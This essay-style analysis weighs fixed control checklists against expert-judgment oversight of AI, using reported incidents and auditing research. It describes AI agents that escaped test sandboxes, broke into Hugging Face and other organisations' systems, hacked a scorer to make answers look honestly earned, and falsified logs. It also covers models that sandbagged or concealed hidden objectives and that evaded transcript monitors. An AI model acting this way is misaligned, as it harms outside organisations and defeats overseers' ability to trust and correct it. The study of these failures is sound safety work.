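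A week later the server crashed, and another alert followed on 5 July. This time responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. The responders took it offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again on 8 July, and they broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports. OpenAI discovered its models' role through an alert on 19 July about what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. Responders investigating the alert found stolen passwords and similar credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced.

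OpenAI's monitoring tools, which are ordinary controls, worked on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The failure on 27 June was a failure of judgment by people who had most of the relevant facts. This favours a fixed rule about when to act, such as stopping any test whose agents are found outside their sandbox. OpenAI's later 30-minute limit for dismissing a top-priority alert is close to such a rule. It might not have been enough, though, because somebody still has to give the alert top priority, and OpenAI could have restarted the test after repairs, as it did in July.

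Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. On 5 July, the incident response leaders did not realise that the agents' messages mattered, although responders had seen the agents exchanging them eight days earlier. At Oakden, too, people who knew about the danger did not tell those who could have intervened.

A catalogue would have had trouble preventing the attack. An auditor could have confirmed that the test machines had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through previously unknown software flaws. The shared server, the models' skill and the slow response together made the kind of dangerous combination that supporters of expert judgment warn about. An expert who knew how skilled these models were might have objected to any shared server, but OpenAI's own experts had the chance and either did not object or did so unsuccessfully.

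OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but a monitor that catches a particular attack is easier to build after that attack has happened.

### What outside investigators could ask

OpenAI then invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

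They also corrected the usual explanation of the motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could make their answers look honestly earned. A fix that only hid the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive. Discovering the motive required people who could read the transcripts and follow the agents' reasoning.

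The investigators also said OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only one particular flaw in each target. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own report left out the specific prompt.

However, the investigation covered only seven agreed questions. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and how it had arisen in training. The outsiders could therefore explain in detail why agents attacked Hugging Face, but they had no mandate to examine why staff had let the test continue on 27 June.

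### Anthropic's four incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the attack, which prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that staff began the review on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. They reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

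An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access. Neither company realised this until the July review.

The fourth incident dated from January and surfaced while Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model tried to abandon its task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. The session ended only when the model used up its computing budget. Runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to step in.

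| Case | What seemed fine | Earliest known warning | How the company found out | Delay after the harm began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Tests and user trials | Expert testers' unease before release | Users' reactions and internal data | Two to three days |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No direct internet route | Staff observations in May | An alert about other activity, then a match with Hugging Face's evidence | About nine days |
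| Anthropic, first three | Tests supposedly offline | None reported | A search of old test runs | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic, fourth | Test supposedly offline | None reported | Gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |

No outside evaluator was the first to discover the problem in any of these cases, though METR's request for evidence led Anthropic to the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

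### Why both sides can cite Anthropic

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. This is a strong example in favour of control catalogues, because an auditor can check a network route without a theory about the model's goals. But the audit's inventory would have had to include Irregular's environments, not just Anthropic's own machines.

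Supporters of expert judgment can answer that isolation will sometimes fail, and then the outcome depends on how the model behaves. But Anthropic's pre-release auditing used expert judgment as well as fixed tests, and it had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Staff had all the access they wanted and also used an automated auditor to look for bad behaviour. Even so, the auditing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A fixed set of tests could easily leave out such an exercise too, since nobody had thought of it.

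Judgment worked better afterwards, but only on the second attempt. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This assessment relied heavily on the models' statements that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had studied the transcripts more closely and changed its mind, concluding that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue and had been reckless about possible harm.

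The most worrying model was Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers restarted it from points in the original transcript and added stronger hints that it was dealing with real systems. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An auditor who found the open network route and had it closed would have had no reason to run this experiment, but the result matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model elsewhere.

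Anthropic also had a faint warning about Mythos 5 during training. It trained one version with exercises that taught the model to respect limits, and another without them. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-4o, when it gave more weight to strong evidence that people would like the model than to weak evidence of a problem. A written threshold would not have helped Anthropic unless it had been so strict that ordinary variation could trigger it.

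Expert evaluators need controls of their own. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in August that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people. UK AISI paused its riskiest tests in response, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered the design of its tests before resuming most of its testing around the start of October.

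UK AISI has also described a case in which controls worked. Staff had accidentally given a model an impossible test, and the model tried to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* says the attempt could have succeeded if the systems had been less secure.

### Models with planted secrets

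Real incidents cannot show what share of dangerous behaviour auditors find, because nobody knows how much they miss. Researchers can get round this by giving a model a hidden fault and asking auditors to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that rates answers during training, even at the expense of what users wanted, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, as *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also reports. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it.

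This result is encouraging for expert auditors with deep access, but it is one experiment on one model. Only one team lacked the extra access, so it may simply have been a weaker team. The teams had no problem-free models to examine, so the experiment could not measure how often they would have wrongly flagged one. Nobody can repeat the exercise with the same people once they know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added innocent models, and the auditors did much worse. Sandbagging means deliously doing badly on a test to hide an ability. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which. The auditors caught one of the two and wrongly accused all three innocent models, so they classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to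 train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 they would have got by tossing a coin for each model.

The auditors made mistakes partly because they followed misleading leads. The other group had given the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, which made innocent models look suspicious. An expert's freedom to pursue anything strange is an advantage over a checklist only if she can tell which oddities matter.

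A routine procedure worked better. When the auditors trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the test, it recovered its full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it couldn't reliably identify the ones that were. But an overseer can find out what a model can do without knowing whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now, and a catalogue could require it before every test of dangerous abilities.

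The auditors' task may have been harder than it would be in real life, because people had trained the models specifically to fool them. It may also have been easier, because a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might resist training meant to counter the sandbagging.

### Fixed tests against open-ended search

*AuditBench* comes closer to a direct comparison between lists and judgment, though its auditor is an AI model. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model for each set of tools.

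The auditor found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it was free to ask anything. Its success rate fell to 30.9% when the researchers also gave it results from 106 prepared scenarios. In attempts where it read the summaries of those results, it questioned the model only about a third as often and spent many of its remaining questions on ideas from the summaries. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict a similar result for a company with a long list to complete, although the cause here was distraction rather than a reward.

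The effect of the prepared scenarios varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. The auditor discovered a model's tendency to give in to users who were wrong, a fault similar to GPT-4o's, in 41 of 64 attempts with the prepared scenarios, compared with 17 without them. But it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the scenarios, compared with 60 without them.

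In the most successful method, the auditor used a tool that automatically wrote many varied prompts and collected the model's responses. The auditor could also give the tool hints about where to look. This method raised the auditor's success rate to 58%. The tool forced the auditor to search widely, which it tended not to do on its own. The method fits neither side's description, but a catalogue could do something similar for human experts by requiring them to cover a wide range of situations without prescribing the questions.

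I would not put much weight on the gap between 35.5% and 30.9%. The prepared scenarios mostly concerned sabotage, and their writers had not designed them to find these 14 behaviours, so better scenarios might have helped. The best tool's advantage also nearly disappeared on the models that were hardest to audit, where no tool improved on free questioning by more than 2.1 percentage points. An experiment that gave some human auditors a catalogue and let others choose their own methods would be more useful for deciding between the two kinds of oversight.

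### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness makes tests of ordinary models harder to interpret. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

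That experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. A study by Knecht and others, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

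In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. Anthropic suspects that training in so many simulated environments may make models too ready to conclude that they are in one. People usually worry about nearly the reverse, that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

The same problem complicated Anthropic's attempts to measure improvement. Its researchers built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that the situation was fake in some way. The newer models may therefore be safer than they appear in these results, if they would stop when they faced a real target. Or they may, like Mythos 5, mistake a real target for a fake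 one.

A model can recognise improvised tests as well as fixed ones, because an expert's scenario can look artificial too. But an expert with access to the model's internal workings can also adjust its internal activity, which an auditor who sees only its answers cannot do. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment by Hua and others, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. When they adjusted its internal activity, it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

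### How far other industries' records carry over

Care homes also behaved differently when they expected an inspection, and regulators responded with unannounced visits. AI overseers have no exact equivalent, because a model may recognise a test even without advance notice. They can monitor real use instead, but people may be harmed before overseers see a problem.

AI also changes faster than the organisations in the other records. Oakden's care hardly changed in a decade, so an inspector who understood it in 2008 would still have been right in 2016. Knowledge about Mythos 5 is already a poor guide to how often its successors cause harm in Anthropic's simulation. An evaluator's knowledge of the company should last longer. If she learns that contractors build its tests and nobody checks the network settings, the same will probably be true when the next model is tested, unless someone fixes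 it.

Serious incidents are also far too few for the methods researchers used on company accounts. Donelson and colleagues had more than 14,000 audit opinions to compare with later frauds. Nobody can calculate what share of dangerous AI behaviour an audit catches from sets of two or four incidents, and a single new case could reasonably change someone's mind.

Automated auditors are the largest difference between AI oversight and bank supervision, and they could favour either control catalogues or judgment-based oversight. In Anthropic's wider search, a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts and a Claude model then reviewed them all, which no human inspector could do. If machines can read everything, an overseer depends less on sampling, and expert attention becomes less scarce. Researchers can also restart a model from the middle of an incident and change one detail, whereas nobody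 can rerun Northern Rock's last year with a different supervisor.

But these auditors make mistakes. An AI search carried out the review that missed Anthropic's fourth incident. Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts afterwards, would have caught Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's stated reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

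Wijk and colleagues had a similar difficulty at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. OpenAI gave them the computing for free, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

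Wijk and colleagues found that AI agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples they found were small experiments and easy to spot, though better forgeries would have been harder to spot. OpenAI reported that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. An auditor who relies on a company's logs would want to know which finding holds for her sample.

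These difficulties may get worse. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's study of cheating, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought.

The older records are most useful where people made the mistakes. On-call staff let a suspicious test continue, and two companies each assumed that someone had closed a network route. A bank supervisor or care inspector would recognise both mistakes, which don't depend on how a neural network works.

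### The incidents nobody has reported

The known cases come mostly from organisations that looked for problems and published what they found. A company that has never searched its old test runs therefore appears to have a clean record. Anthropic found its incidents only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look, and it has urged other companies to search too.

The first stage of the wider scan looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a model that did something harmful without going online. All four incidents came from one contractor's cybersecurity tests, which may be because the danger was there or because investigators could most easily recognise it there. The Good-Turing estimate is little help with a sample selected this way.

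Successes often go unreported too. If a closed network route stops an agent, the company has little reason to announce it. If an evaluator persuades a company to fix a model before release, the public may never hear about the fault or the fix. UK AISI's report of a failed attempt on its own systems is unusual. Published cases therefore understate how well both controls and experts work, and nobody can say which they understate more.

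An absence of known incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe, because incidents can go undetected for months. In March 2026, METR based some of its confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 on weeks of public use without a major incident. But an early version of the model had broken into another organisation's systems during a test in January, and Anthropic did not find out until August.
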